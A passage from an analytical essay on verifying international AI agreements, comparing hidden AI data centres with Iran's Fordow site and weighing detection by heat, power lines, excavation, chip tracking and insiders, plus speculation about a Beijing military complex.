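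The 10-megawatt limit is tentative. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis. Four misses are a small sample, and nobody was trying to hide the buildings tested. If owners try to hide their sites, the two researchers think inspectors can't rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 megawatts, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. Rahman is confident that the largest data centres cannot be hidden.

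Burying a data centre hides the hall but requires an excavation. A 100-megawatt tunnel complex with as much floor area per megawatt as Yandex's roomy site at Kaluga would produce about 1.6 million cubic metres of rock, more than twenty times the middle estimate for Fordow. Even with a tenth of that floor area, it would produce twice as much as Fordow. Satellites can photograph the excavated rock, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts could easily tell an underground data centre from other digging.

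A hidden AI site still has to release its heat, so Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images especially promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects such images to work best together with inspections of suspect sites. That seems right, because many industrial plants also release heat. Seismic sensors could detect underground pumps and fans, but they have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites.

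Electricity use is harder to hide by burying a site, because the supply has to cross the surface. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that public satellite images already show the power lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power. The paper calls it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried transmission lines.

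Utility records could also reveal a load that stays flat day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and many other users have flat loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. An unexplained 10-megawatt load is therefore only a reason to look closer. Inspectors also need the utility's help to get the records, which a hostile state is unlikely to allow.

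**Chip purchases** leave records regardless of where the chips end up. This is the greatest difference from Fordow. Iran made its own centrifuges, whereas nearly all advanced AI chips depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and three makers of high-speed memory. *An International Agreement* expects that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips ahead of searching for secret buildings.

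Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's list of known sites covers only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. At a kilowatt each, these chips could fill a one-gigawatt site, although nothing suggests that they are all in one place.

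The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A, its proposed verified deal between the United States and China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the plan, say about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. These figures are compatible with Epoch's 15%, because owners would declare most sites themselves. Still, 1.5% of today's chips is about 300,000, enough in principle to complete more than the table's frontier run within a year. If splitting them across small sites tripled the computing needed, they could complete about 40% of that run in the same time.

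A secret buyer may also have to pay more for hardware. If buying indirectly raised hardware prices by half, an AI site would cost $59 million per megawatt instead of $44 million, so the same budget would buy about 25% less capacity. That loss is well above the one from burying the site. The 50% premium is invented, but even a moderate premium on the chips would add more to the cost than burial does.

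Customs and banking data offer further checks. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed the needs of a region's declared data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also checking the suppliers of other specialised parts. It proposes borrowing the IAEA's checks of design information so that inspectors could make sure a declared data centre has no hidden rooms.

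Insiders may be the best source when satellite images show a site but not its purpose, as they reportedly were at Fordow. Burial doesn't stop insiders from talking, and it adds tunnellers and engineers to the people who know about the site. Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, legal protection and regular interviews with staff. They cite the precedent of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information.

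Nobody has published a good estimate of how often insiders would talk, but a simple model shows why the number of people matters. If each person has a 0.1% chance of talking in any year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people has a 39% chance of a leak each year and a 78% chance over three years. With 50 people, the three-year chance is 14%. In practice, people's decisions to talk are not independent, since colleagues share grievances and fears, and a leak may never reach anyone who believes it.

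If discovery would close a secret site, the cost of secrecy includes the chips' lost operating time. With a constant 20% annual risk of discovery and closure, chips that last 4.15 years would run for only 2.8 years on average. That is a loss of about a third, before counting any premium on the chips or delay in construction. This calculation applies only where outsiders can force a shutdown, and exposure did not close the plant at Fordow.

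### The Beijing complex

A very large military site under construction in Beijing shows how hard it is to infer a site's purpose from its excavation. The Financial Times reported on it on 30 January 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. American intelligence officials believed that work had started in mid-2024 and that deep holes on the roughly 1,500-acre site would hold bunkers to protect China's leaders in a war. Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst for the American government, saw signs of several underground facilities joined by passages but said, as quoted by Taiwan News, that "additional data and information is needed to more fully assess this construction".

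A former American intelligence official thought the site would replace China's Cold War command centre in the Western Hills. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports this view and the Chinese embassy's reply that it was "not aware of the details". Al Jazeera compared satellite images from January and April 2026 and found that concrete buildings were going up and being roofed. There were noticeably fewer cranes by April, possibly because some of the work was nearly finished.

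None of this reporting mentions AI. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex might hide a data centre. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Webster notes that the site is big enough, that guards and secrecy would attract no extra attention there, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site and describes his own search for signs of it as preliminary and non-specialist.

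The observations give the speculation almost no support, though it is not absurd. Anyone would expect deep pits, guards and bans on photography at a wartime command centre. These features are about as likely with or without a hidden data centre, so an analyst who put the chance of one at one in fifty beforehand should still do so after seeing them. Webster adds that China would conceal any evidence of such a programme. That may be true, but then finding no evidence can hardly count against his idea.

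He also argues that training favours a single large campus because signals between distant sites take time. Rahman's model supports that conclusion, but the losses in it come from limited bandwidth and drift between copies, and signal delay has no significant effect.

Better evidence would be a sign of something that a data centre needs and a bunker doesn't. A 100-megawatt site would need a large electricity supply and give off heat day and night. An unexplained substation, or records of tens of thousands of chips going to the Chinese military, would deserve much more weight than another photograph of an excavation. At Fordow, the equivalent evidence was reports of cascade piping inside the tunnel.

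### A fixed amount of uranium and a moving frontier

Someone might object that a small AI site might be enough for something dangerous even if it could handle only a low share of a frontier run. Fordow was tiny compared with Natanz, but given a supply of low-enriched uranium, it could still have made enough uranium for a bomb or two a year. The amount needed for a bomb, roughly 25 kilograms, doesn't depend on how many bombs rivals have.

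The objection is stronger for AI in one way, because the requirement shrinks. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing, so a site that is too small today may be large enough later. Let K be the FLOP that some ability needs now, C the FLOP the site can perform in a year and h the time in which the requirement halves. The site can then train such a model in a single year after a wait of

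wait = h × log2(K / C)

For the frontier run in the table, K / C is 25 at 10 megawatts and 2.5 at 100. If the requirement halves every year, an illustrative rate, the wait is about 4.6 years at the smaller site and 1.3 years at the larger one. Halving every six months would cut both waits in half. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as the dangerous amount of computing falls, inspectors have to look for smaller sites, which are more numerous and harder to recognise. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the tracking of new chips does.

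But the frontier also moves. If the record for a single data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 250-fold during the smaller site's wait and fivefold during the larger one's. At half that pace, it would still grow 16-fold during the smaller site's wait. By the time the hidden site's owner could build what the leaders had years before, the leaders would have something much stronger.

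How reassuring that is depends on the danger. A state that wants a lasting advantage over its rivals gets little from an old model, but an attacker who wants help breaking into a computer needs only to beat the target's defences. Some targets will never have the newest AI to defend them. Such uses have a fixed threshold, as uranium does, and small sites will pass more of these thresholds every year.

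AI differs from uranium in two further ways, one that makes a small site less useful and one that makes it more useful. A trained model needs chips to run, whereas a finished bomb no longer needs centrifuges, so a small site also limits how many copies of a model its owner can use at once. But a thief can copy a trained model exactly, which lets a hidden site run a stolen model without doing any of the training. In that case, the site's share of a frontier run doesn't measure what it can do.

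An agreement to slow AI development would change the calculation again. Rodriguez and Cox report the view behind Plan A that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones, but this assumes that the open projects keep advancing. If every declared developer stopped at today's level, a hidden 100-megawatt site could catch up in a few years at the rate assumed above, and then pass them. Bans on research into better algorithms might delay this, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open by how much. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve their best estimates a good deal.
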